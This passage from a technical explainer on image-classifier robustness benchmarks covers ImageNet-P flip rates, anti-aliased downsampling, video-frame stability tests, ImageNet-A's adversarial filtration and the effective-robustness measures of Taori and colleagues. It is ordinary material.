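| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 78.3 |

ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than VGG-19 but a higher mFR. Much of this reversal seems to come from the tests including different perturbations. Six perturbations in ImageNet-P have a counterpart in ImageNet-C: the two noises, motion and zoom blur, snow and brightness. On these six, the two networks are close on both tests, with average flip rates of about 77 each and average corruption errors of 86 for VGG-19 and 84 for ResNet-18. VGG-19's advantage on ImageNet-P comes from the four geometric perturbations, which have no counterpart in ImageNet-C. Its flip rate on these averages 51, against 67 for ResNet-18. ResNet-18 does much better on pixelation, which is only in ImageNet-C.

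Hendrycks and Dietterich also concluded that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations and more robust to corruptions. The top-5 distance rose from 78.6 to 80.5, which supports the conclusion about perturbations, but the mFR fell slightly, which suggests the opposite.

Some methods improved only one kind of robustness. Two networks that process an image at several scales had mCEs of 73.3 and 73.6, against 76.7 for ResNet-50, but were not noticeably more stable. Stability training, which trains a network to give similar probabilities for an image and a noisy copy of it, lowered ResNet-50's mFR from 58 to 57 but raised its mCE. Larger networks often did better on both tests. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2 and an mFR of 43.2.

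### Low-pass filtering before downsampling

One cause of instability lies in the way convolutional networks shrink their internal images. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrated the problem with a row of eight numbers:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Max-pooling, a common shrinking step, takes the larger number from each successive pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Later layers therefore receive very different values after a tiny shift in the input.

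Max-pooling in effect finds the larger of every two neighbours, including overlapping pairs, and then keeps only every second result. The second step causes aliasing, in which fine detail that falls between the kept positions is lost or distorted. The standard remedy in signal processing is a low-pass filter, a slight blur that removes fine detail before any values are discarded. Zhang inserted this blur between the two steps. The example then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it, which are much closer together than without the blur. The same change works for other layers that skip positions.

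The strongest filter that Zhang tested on ImageNet reduced ResNet-50's mFR from 58.0 to 51.2, its average flip probability from 7.92% to 6.90%, and its mCE from 76.4 to 73.4. The filters also raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, so the gain in stability did not come from a loss of accuracy. Higher accuracy alone does not explain it either. When Zhang compared the labels predicted for randomly shifted copies of an image, the strongest filter raised agreement by 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points despite improving accuracy more.

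Blurring does not remove the problem completely. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that filtered networks were stable on pictures similar to their training images, but a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the label on unusual ones. They explain that the filter guarantees stability only in a linear system, and a neural network's non-linear steps can create new aliasing after the blur.

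*Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) later modified the approach by using a filter that adapts to the content of each part of the image. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a way of shrinking images that achieves shift invariance without blur, but still recommended a slight blur because it improves accuracy.

### Natural changes between video frames

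Neighbouring frames of a video provide small changes that nobody has to simulate. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, took a frame that a classifier had labelled correctly and measured how often it also labelled nearby frames correctly:

P( f(neighbouring frame) = y, given that f(first frame) = y ).

This formula uses the correct label y but still gives a constant classifier a perfect score. A classifier that always predicts "dog" is right about the first frame only in videos of dogs, and it is also right about the neighbouring frames in those videos.

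Gu and colleagues also compared the stability of 24 trained networks on video frames and under artificial changes. Stability on video correlated strongly with stability under translation (0.97) and brightness changes (0.93), but less with stability under Gaussian noise (0.65) and shot noise (0.59). ImageNet-P includes all four changes, so its translation and brightness results may be a better guide to stability on video than its noise results.

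People did not check the frames in that study, and some neighbouring frames may have differed substantially because the camera or the object moved quickly. To avoid this problem, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021) built two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*. They chose one anchor frame at random from each video and took up to ten frames, or about 0.3 seconds, on either side. Four expert annotators then compared the frames with their anchors and discarded pairs with wrong labels or clear differences in motion, background or blur, which left about 81% of the pairs. Together, the two sets contain 3,139 anchors and 57,897 images.

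Their score, called pm-k accuracy, depends on the worst frame. Let N(a) be the frames that annotators judged similar to anchor a, all within k frames of it. Then

pm-k accuracy = share of anchors a for which f(b) = y for every frame b in N(a).

Under pm-k accuracy, a classifier that labels 19 of 20 similar frames correctly gets no credit for that video, so the metric is much stricter than an average over frames. It is also much harder to game than mFR, because a constant classifier gets credit only for videos of the one class it predicts.

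The table shows accuracy in per cent on the anchor frames and on the worst frames, with k = 10. The two middle rows are for networks trained further on video frames.

| Classifier | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | YTBB-Robust, anchor | YTBB-Robust, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 67.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50, video training | 80.8 | 65.7 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
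| ResNet-152, video training | 84.8 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 84.7 |
| CLIP | 95.3 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 88.5 |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, extra training on video raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 13 points, but the drop from anchor to worst frame stayed at about 15 points. For CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images, the drop was only 6.1 points. Differences of a point or two mean little because the set has just 1,109 anchors and ResNet-50's accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

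Bad frames are not the main cause of the drops. In an earlier version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues (2019) repeated the test without the annotators' corrections, and the drop for ResNet-152 grew by less than two points on either set. Training on artificial noise, blur or compression did not help much.

Shankar and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 directly on a worst-frame objective. Its drop shrank to 6.4 points, but its accuracy on the anchor frames was only 36.2%. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks show a milder version of the same trade-off. Taori and colleagues found that these networks had higher worst-frame accuracy than expected from their anchor accuracy, but on average lower worst-frame accuracy than comparable networks without such training. Among the networks trained on extra data, they found that only EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student Training combined high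 accuracy with substantially better stability than expected.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

New research now uses ImageNet-P only occasionally, while ImageNet-C remains a common test. *LayerMix* (Ahmad, Morle and Rahimi, 2025), a study of data augmentation, included ImageNet-P among its datasets. *LCA* (Tran, Vargas and Than, 2026) used CIFAR-100-P, a version with small images, but measured accuracy instead of flips.

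Other recent work also studies small perturbations but measures their effects differently. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how far a perturbation moves a network's internal representation of an image, and uses this to predict accuracy on the perturbed image. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applies flip rates to models that take images and text. It compares each altered image with the original, as ImageNet-P does for noise, and also reports the share of images where at least one alteration changes the answer. Neither number is comparable with an mFR, because the images and perturbations differ and neither is divided by AlexNet's score.

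## Measuring accuracy on hard natural photographs with ImageNet-A

Unlike ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, ImageNet-A contains 7,500 new, unaltered photographs from 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Classifiers are scored by top-1 accuracy, where higher is better, and the calculation does not involve AlexNet. Hendrycks and colleagues released the set in 2019 and published their paper at a computer vision conference in 2021.

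Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A by adversarial filtration, which means building a test set only from images that a chosen model gets wrong. They chose ResNet-50 because it was widely used. The technique came from research on text, where it usually removed only the easiest examples. For ImageNet-A, they also removed examples of medium difficulty.

ImageNet-A leaves out photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, in order to exclude those that a network can classify from a spurious cue, such as the green pasture behind a cow. But the filter does not take into account why ResNet-50 was right, so it also removes photographs of cows that the network recognised by their shape. It keeps photographs whose background suggests the wrong class. ImageNet-A therefore still contains background cues, many of them misleading.

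### From 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose the classes. Many ImageNet classes are so alike that confusing them is a minor error. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted the validation errors of 962 models by type. After allowing for images with several valid labels, they found that confusions between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of a model's errors on animals and other organisms.

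Hendrycks and colleagues wanted 200 classes where mistaking one for another would be an egregious error, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They avoided rare classes ("snow leopard"), products whose appearance had changed since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), common backdrops ("valley") and groups of classes that tend to overlap ("sink" and "medicine cabinet").

They then downloaded photographs using the labels and tags that users had supplied. The animal photographs came mainly from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and the object photographs from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was too small, since some classes would have had no images left after the first filter.

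Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks trained on all 1,000 classes. They trained one further on the 200 chosen classes and ignored the other's outputs for the remaining 800. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, normally five overlapping regions and their mirror images. The researchers deleted a photograph if either network classified any of the crops correctly. To remove near misses, they also deleted it if either network gave the correct class a confidence above 15%.

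Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common among the remaining photographs. To make the errors more varied, Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 examples of each confusion. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then spent several months selecting clear photographs that showed only one class.

The numbers for dragonflies show how selective the process was:

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
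|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| Cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Selection by hand | 80 |

The filter removed 89% of the photographs, so the ResNet-50 networks could recognise most dragonflies from at least one crop, or came close. The cap then changed the mix of errors by allowing each confusion to appear at most 15 times, so the 1,452 photographs must have included at least 97 different wrong answers. The final 80 are about one in a thousand of the original photographs, although the students could have picked hundreds more given more time. A classifier's score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't estimate how often it would recognise dragonflies on iNaturalist.

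The selected photographs differ considerably from ImageNet's. The Fréchet inception distance is about 50 between ImageNet-A and the validation images but about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets. People can still classify most of the photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate their graduate students' accuracy at about 90%.

### Scoring with 200 of the 1,000 outputs

Only 200 of a classifier's 1,000 logits count on ImageNet-A. If T is the set of 200 classes and zₖ is the logit for class k, then

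predicted label = the class k in T with the largest zₖ

accuracy = number of correct predicted labels / 7,500.

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) follows this rule and drops the other 800 logits before applying the softmax function. Dropping them afterwards would give the same predicted labels but lower confidences, because some of the probability would still be assigned to the other 800 classes.

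*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNeXt-50 network labelled a photograph of a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" with a confidence of 0.73. "Park bench" is not one of the 200 classes, so under the standard rule the network's answer would be its highest-ranked class among the 200.

If the correct class ranks first among all 1,000 classes, it also ranks first among the 200. Scoring with all 1,000 outputs therefore cannot raise the accuracy. It lowers the accuracy expected from random guessing from 0.5% to 0.1%.

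Two mistakes can make an ImageNet-A score wrong. The first is to misnumber the classes. ImageNet-A comes as 200 folders, one per class, and a program that numbers them from 0 to 199 and compares those numbers directly with a network's 1,000 outputs will count nearly every answer as wrong. If a modern network's accuracy is a fraction of a percent, this mistake is a more likely cause than the photographs. The second is to use the wrong class list from the paper's appendix, which prints two different lists of 200 classes for ImageNet-A. The correct list begins with stingray and goldfinch, as does the one on Hugging Face's *imagenet a* download page.

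To calculate the drop in accuracy, a tester should also measure clean accuracy on the same 200 classes. Most classifiers score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet images of these classes. DenseNet-121 scores about 2% on ImageNet-A, a drop of roughly 90 percentage points. The drop would look like only 72 points if the tester started from the model's accuracy on all 1,000 classes, which is 74.4%. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a set of scores for a large collection of public models, uses the same 200 classes for this comparison.

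### Common kinds of error

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of error. In one, networks extend a visual concept too far. For example, they mistake metal objects for sundials and thin radiating lines for harvestmen, a kind of long-legged arachnid. In another, networks rely too much on colour and texture. One network confidently labelled a photograph "banana" but classified it correctly once its colours had changed.

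Backgrounds also mislead networks, because training associates the whole picture with its label. Wood can lead to the answer "nail", snow to "shovel", and leafy branches to "capuchin" (a monkey). Predictions can also be erratic. A network's answers for different frames of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

These are examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not count how often each kind of error occurs. Li and colleagues estimated how often the background is involved. They made heat maps of the regions that most influenced ResNeXt-50's answers on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. The network misclassified 94 of the photographs, and in about 70% of those the highlighted region did not overlap with the object. The estimate is rough because they judged the overlap by eye and a heat map shows only approximately what caused an answer.

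### Attempts to raise accuracy, 2019 to 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues first kept the ResNet-50 design and changed only its training. The baseline was a newly trained network, not one of the two used in the filter. In the next table, adversarial training means training on images altered by an attack program. Cutout hides random parts of a training image, and Moment Exchange swaps statistics of the internal features between images. Mixup blends two images and their labels, while CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The networks in the last two rows trained on another labelled collection before ImageNet. Places365 contains pictures of scenes, and ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 classes.

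| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 1.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 2.3 |
| AugMix | 3.8 |
| Cutout | 4.4 |
| Moment Exchange | 5.5 |
| Mixup | 6.6 |
| CutMix | 7.3 |
| Places365 first | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-21K first | 11.4 |

AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet clearly reduced errors on ImageNet-C but did little on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-A can reveal the limits of methods that work on artificial corruptions. However, the small gains are partly a result of the filter. For a typical photograph in the set, ResNet-50 gave the correct class a confidence of at most 15%, so a method can raise that confidence considerably without changing the predicted label.

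Further training the ordinary ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A left its accuracy on the other 20% below 2%, no better than before. The training set had only about 30 photographs per class, and they had been selected to cause varied errors, so the network may have found few patterns that carried over to the test photographs.

Changing the network's design helped more. Squeeze-and-Excitation rescales a layer's outputs using information from the whole image. Res2Net is a variant of ResNet that combines features at several scales. DeiT is a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, with strong data augmentation.

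| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 2.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 6.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, largest version | 10.2 |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| DeiT-small | 19.1 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 |

Some of DeiT's advantage may come from its augmentation, which included Mixup. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better designs were a promising way to improve robustness, and that ten times as much labelled training data gave only a limited gain.

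Later results suggest that data and training matter more than this estimate implies. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested two public versions of ResNet-50 with the same design on ImageNet-A. The original scored 0.2%, and a newer one, trained with more augmentation, scored 16.6%. A CLIP network scored 71.3% without any training on ImageNet's labels. Xie and colleagues had already reached 83.7% with EfficientNet-L2 and Noisy Student Training.

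### How far ResNet-50's errors are general

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that ImageNet-A reveals weaknesses that many networks share. Their main evidence is that networks that played no part in selecting the photographs also misclassify most of them. AlexNet, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 all score about 2%, although their designs differ considerably. If a network made its errors independently of ResNet-50 and had 90% accuracy on ordinary images of the 200 classes, it should score far above 2% on ImageNet-A. The errors might not have carried over, because in research on text, examples that fooled one model had often failed to fool weaker ones.

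Peychev and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which independently trained networks made errors on the same images more often than their accuracy would predict, while networks and people did so barely more than chance. They also cite evidence that training with different data and objectives makes networks' errors more diverse. This would help explain why CLIP does much better on ImageNet-A than networks trained only on ImageNet.

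The objection to adversarial filtration is that it measures the worst case. In *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) argues that a test made only of images that models get wrong underestimates what models can do, and that success on a very hard test does not guarantee success on an easy one. He built a test set with both easy and difficult pictures. Ten networks averaged about 30% accuracy on it, compared with about 5% on the 11 ImageNet-A classes that the two sets share.

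Filtering also biases comparisons between networks against the model used to filter. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images in several test sets, including ImageNet-A, that one CLIP network misclassified however they cropped them. After they removed doubtful labels, that network scored 1.9% on the remaining 10,980 images. AlexNet, a much weaker network in general, scored 7.3%, and an EfficientNet-L2 scored 39.0%. A second CLIP network, which takes larger images, scored 2.0%, so the filtering also put a closely related network at a disadvantage.

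The same must be true of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that the set contains failures of the PyTorch version of ResNet-50, and it specifies the version because versions differ subtly. The original public version scores 0.2%, below the 0.5% expected from guessing, and this score does not measure its ability. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new network with the same design, which scored 2.2%, so retraining made only a small difference.

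The transfer to other networks is good evidence that classifiers trained only on ImageNet before about 2021 shared many weaknesses. It is much weaker evidence about networks trained on other images or in other ways. A low score does not mean that a network usually fails on natural photographs. The filter also pushes ImageNet-A accuracy towards zero for networks similar to ResNet-50, which distorts its relationship with clean accuracy.

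### Backgrounds and small objects

A network may fail on an ImageNet-A photograph because the object looks unusual, or because it is small and surrounded by other things. Hendrycks and colleagues meant the set to test general robustness and did not separate these causes. Li and colleagues noticed that the objects are often smaller than in ImageNet and the backgrounds more cluttered or unusual. Some stingrays, for example, are lying on a shore instead of swimming.

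They first tested this explanation with object detectors, which propose regions of a picture and classify each one. They trained the detectors on ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn boxes around objects, and took the class of the most confident detection as the answer. With input images of the same size, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.2% for ResNet-50 and from 7.4% to 22.3% for ResNeXt-101. It rose from 38.1% to 45.7% for EfficientNet-B7, which classified regions proposed by another detector. Some of the gain for the first two networks may come from their extra training, which covered only the 200 classes in the test.

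In a second experiment, ten volunteers cropped the photographs by hand to leave little more than the object. The networks had no further training. In the table, AdvProp is a training method that uses attacked images as additional examples.

| Network | Original photographs (%) | Cropped photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8 | 29.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
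| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | 59.6 |

Cropping removes the background, but resizing the crop to fit the network also enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on crops that kept the object at roughly its size in the original input, and its accuracy was 16.9%. They therefore attribute the rise from 0% to 16.9% mainly to removing the background, and the further rise to 25.2% mainly to enlarging the object.

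ResNet-50's starting score of 0% somewhat exaggerates the first effect. ImageNet-A excludes every photograph that the filter networks classified correctly, so almost any change to the images can only raise that score. The two EfficientNets' gains of 11 to 15 points are less exaggerated, although they combine both effects.

Borji cropped 393 photographs in a similar way and found that accuracy improved in all 11 classes he used, despite the low resolution of the crops. He argues that most ImageNet-A photographs have no clear main object. Taesiri and colleagues used a detector for 1,203 kinds of object and also found more objects per picture in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet images of the same classes.

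However, clutter alone does not make the test unfair. A classifier should still answer "lynx" when the lynx is on a wooden bridge, especially if "bridge" is not among the available answers. Li and colleagues agree that an ideal classifier should cope with unusual backgrounds and small objects. They object mainly to photographs that show several classes, and point out that in many practical systems a separate component locates the object first.

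### Zooming and the centre of the picture

Taesiri and colleagues studied the effect of zoom in more detail. They resized each picture to 36 different scales and took nine crops at each, giving 324 versions. They counted a picture as correctly classified if a network got at least one version right. By this measure, ResNet-50 reached 66.7% on ImageNet-A and CLIP reached 98.5%.

Such figures are an upper limit, because choosing the right crop requires knowing the label. They are also easy to reach by luck. A program that guessed independently among 200 classes 324 times would be right at least once for

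1 − (199/200)³²⁴ ≈ 80%

of the pictures, more than ResNet-50's 66.7%. The figure for ResNet-50 is therefore no evidence that it can recognise the objects when they are well framed.

Their other experiments use fixed rules that do not need the label. Enlarging each picture and keeping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Classifying many enlarged crops and keeping the most confident answer raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, from 9.6% to 24.7% and that of the newer ResNet-50 from 16.6% to 29.7%.

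These gains are possible partly because the filter used only ten crops per photograph. A photograph that ResNet-50 could recognise only at greater magnification would have passed the filter and could have entered the test set.

The objects also tend to be in the middle of the image. When Taesiri and colleagues calculated the upper limit separately for each of the nine positions, the limit on ImageNet-A was about 25 points higher for the centre than for the worst position. On most of the other test sets they examined, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. They warn that a network could score higher on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

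This applies less to CLIP. Enlarging the centre lowered its accuracy, perhaps because CLIP uses the surroundings. Keeping the enlarged crop with the most confident prediction did raise CLIP's accuracy, but only from 71.3% to 76.6%.

Testers can therefore check whether a new method improves recognition by also running it on cropped photographs. If the gain disappears, the method has probably improved only how well the network finds the object.

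### Labels and human accuracy

Adversarial filtration tends to collect mislabelled photographs, because a network that correctly recognises the object in one appears to be wrong, so the photograph passes the filter. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs had shown something else, nearly all of these 814 would have passed the first filter and made up about 9% of the 8,925 photographs left. The students' selection by hand was therefore essential.

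It seems to have removed most of these errors. The ten volunteers who cropped the 7,500 photographs for Li and colleagues discarded 127 of them (1.7%) because they showed objects from several classes or an object the volunteers could not recognise even after reading its label. One discarded picture was labelled "ambulance" but contained no ambulance, and another, labelled "pug", also showed a Rottweiler.

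The true share of bad labels could be higher, because the volunteers knew the label in advance and may have accepted look-alikes, as with the vipers in ImageNet. Choosing very different classes reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Taesiri and colleagues found far more errors in ImageNet-Hard. They removed 2,280 of 13,630 images after asking students to check the doubtful ones, and still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. This shows how quickly wrong labels accumulate when a stronger model filters the images, but the figure does not apply to ImageNet-A as a whole. CLIP classified all but about 1.5% of ImageNet-A correctly in at least one crop, so only around 116 of its photographs could have entered ImageNet-Hard.

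Neither group relabelled all of ImageNet-A from scratch, as Volkov and colleagues did for the validation set. A label error rate of 1% or 2% hardly matters for a network that scores 20%, but it limits comparisons among networks that score well above 90%.

The estimate of 90% for human accuracy is also approximate. Li and colleagues ran a separate test with a harder selection, ImageNet-A-Plus. It contains 3,286 photographs cropped so that the object fills a typical share of the picture, and leaves out those that ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. Four people trained on example images of the 200 classes, but two failed to reach 90% on ordinary validation images and took no further part. On 600 photographs from the new set, the other two scored 79.5% and 76.7%. They both got the same 47 photographs (8%) wrong.

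The best network in that study, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, scored 49.6% on the full set of 3,286 photographs. So in 2021, networks trained only on ImageNet still did much worse than people, even with most of the background removed. The networks also did worst on the photographs that neither person recognised, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the photographs themselves.

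## How far validation accuracy predicts the other scores

A network's accuracy on ordinary images can be used to estimate its accuracy on shifted images, or only to predict which of two networks will do better on them. Both predictions work well for ImageNetV2, a test set that closely imitates ImageNet. They are much rougher for ImageNet-C, and on ImageNet-A they fail for networks weaker than ResNet-50.

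### The trend on ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 is a 2019 test set of new photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Networks score lower on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both. Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2. To find the normal relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNetV2, they used 78 standard networks, which had trained only on ImageNet's labelled images and without any method for improving robustness. They fitted a straight line to the results, and its r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 1.00 after rounding. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported an r² of 0.996 for 219 networks.

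Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2, which is lower. For a network with 88.3% clean accuracy, the linear fit gives about 79.7% on ImageNetV2.

Training a network on less of ImageNet lowers its validation accuracy and its accuracy under distribution shift together, roughly along the same trend line. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of the images, and on 125 to 500 of the classes, and all of them stayed close to the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks for small images also stayed close to a line when they varied the network's size, the training time and the optimisation settings. Older methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, followed the same line as neural networks.

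The trend is looser on other natural test sets. The r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. For the anchor frames of the two video sets, it was 0.95 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust.

Recent results mostly agree that clean and shifted accuracy rise together. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared networks that first learn from images without labels. Their clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, on artistic renditions and on ImageNet-A. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests networks on images altered by gradually increasing amounts, also found that the two rise together. Larger networks did better on this test, but their higher clean accuracy explained the advantage. At equal clean accuracy, the larger members of one family of vision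 transformers tended to do slightly worse (partial correlation −0.36).

### Effective and relative robustness

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Taori and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy x to its logit,

logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) ),

which has no upper or lower limit. They then fitted a line to the logits of the standard networks. Converted back to ordinary accuracy, the line gives a baseline β, the accuracy under shift that a standard network with clean accuracy x should have:

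β(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = w × logit(x) + b.

The fit determines the slope w and the offset b. In an invented example with w = 1 and b = −0.7, a network with 76% clean accuracy should score about 61% on the shifted images, and one with 90% should score about 82%. Accuracy drops by 15 points for the first network and 8 for the second, although both are exactly on the line, so a smaller drop does not by itself show that a network is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts.

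Effective robustness measures how far a network f is above the baseline. If acc₁ is clean accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted images,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Relative robustness measures what a method does to a particular network. If f′ is the network f after the method has been applied,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Taori and colleagues use two models to show why these measures are needed. Model A falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B has the higher shifted accuracy, but it loses 14 points while A loses only 5. The invented baseline predicts shifted accuracies of 66.5% for A and 81.7% for B, so A's effective robustness is +8.5 points and B's is −5.7.

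If a new training method turns B into A, effective robustness rises by about 14 points, but the classifier becomes less accurate on both kinds of image. Clean accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and accuracy on the shifted images falls from 76% to 75%, so relative robustness is −1 point. If the method instead turns A into B, relative robustness is +1 point, but effective robustness falls by about 14 points, because a standard network with the same rise in clean accuracy would have gained about 15 points on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful method to have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

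Effective robustness is insufficient on its own, as results from real networks show. A ResNet-50 trained on images with defocus blur had an effective robustness of +1.3 points on ImageNetV2, but its clean accuracy was only 31.9%. On the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-50s trained against attacks had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

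Small values also need caution, because the standard networks ranged from about −0.9 to +1.0 on ImageNetV2, and ordinary versions of ResNet-50 from −0.8 to +0.3. A single network with an effective robustness of one point may therefore be no more robust than a standard one. Consistent results across several networks are stronger evidence. Four ResNeXt-101 networks trained on Instagram pictures all had values between +1.3 and +1.6, and a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had +2.1. But extra data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on the 300 million images of JFT had −0.2.

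This scatter also means that clean accuracy reliably predicts which of two networks will score higher on ImageNetV2 only when their clean accuracies are a few points apart. A ResNet-50 with CutMix had a clean accuracy of 78.6%, and a 101-layer ResNet with Squeeze-and-Excitation had 78.4%. The first had an effective robustness of −1.1 and the second +0.4, so the second scored more than a point higher on ImageNetV2.

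### Weaker predictions for corruptions and label changes

The next table shows how accuracy on corrupted images varies among networks with similar clean accuracy. The figures, in per cent, come from Taori and colleagues, who averaged over 38 corruption conditions, counting corruptions from released files separately from those applied in memory. These averages are not comparable with mCE or plain accuracy on ImageNet-C. Xception is a convolutional network with standard training. FixResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 that corrects for a difference in image resolution between training and testing. The last column gives effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in percentage points.

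| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.1 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| Xception | 78.8 | 51.7 | +0.1 |
| FixResNet-50 | 79.0 | 43.3 | −0.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 85.4 | 65.5 | +1.3 |
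| EfficientNet-B8, AdvProp | 85.4 | 71.9 | +0.5 |

At a clean accuracy of about 76%, accuracy on corrupted images ranges from 42% to 58%. Augmentation explains much of that range, but standard networks vary too. Xception and FixResNet-50, for example, differ by more than eight points on corrupted images despite having nearly the same clean accuracy. Large differences in clean accuracy predict the ranking on corrupted images somewhat better, since both networks above 85% clean accuracy score higher than all the others in the table.

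The strength of the trend also depends on the corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller images than ImageNet-C, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.99 for fog and 0.94 for brightness, but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise. Many corruptions gave a more linear trend on ImageNet-C, so the Gaussian noise figure cannot be assumed to hold there. Miller and colleagues did not find out why the trends differ between the two datasets.

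ImageNet-P's mFR counts changes of label instead of errors, so whether validation accuracy predicts its level is a separate question, but the order of networks is easier to check. Across the seven networks listed above with Hendrycks and Dietterich's clean error, mCE and mFR, clean error gives the same order as mFR for 20 of the 21 pairs and the same order as mCE for 19. However, these networks differ in clean accuracy by up to 20 points, which makes their order easy to predict. Zhang's low-pass filters made ResNet-50 much more stable but barely more accurate, which shows that clean accuracy is a weak guide to stability among similar networks.

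### From robustness on corruptions to natural photographs

A method can raise accuracy on corrupted images far above the trend. To test whether such gains carry over to natural photographs, Taori and colleagues calculated the effective robustness of every network outside the standard group, both on corruptions and on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. With attacks in place of corruptions, the correlation was −0.05.

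A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, for example, is almost 17 points more accurate on corrupted images than an ordinary ResNet-50, but its ImageNetV2 score is within a tenth of a point of what its clean accuracy predicts.

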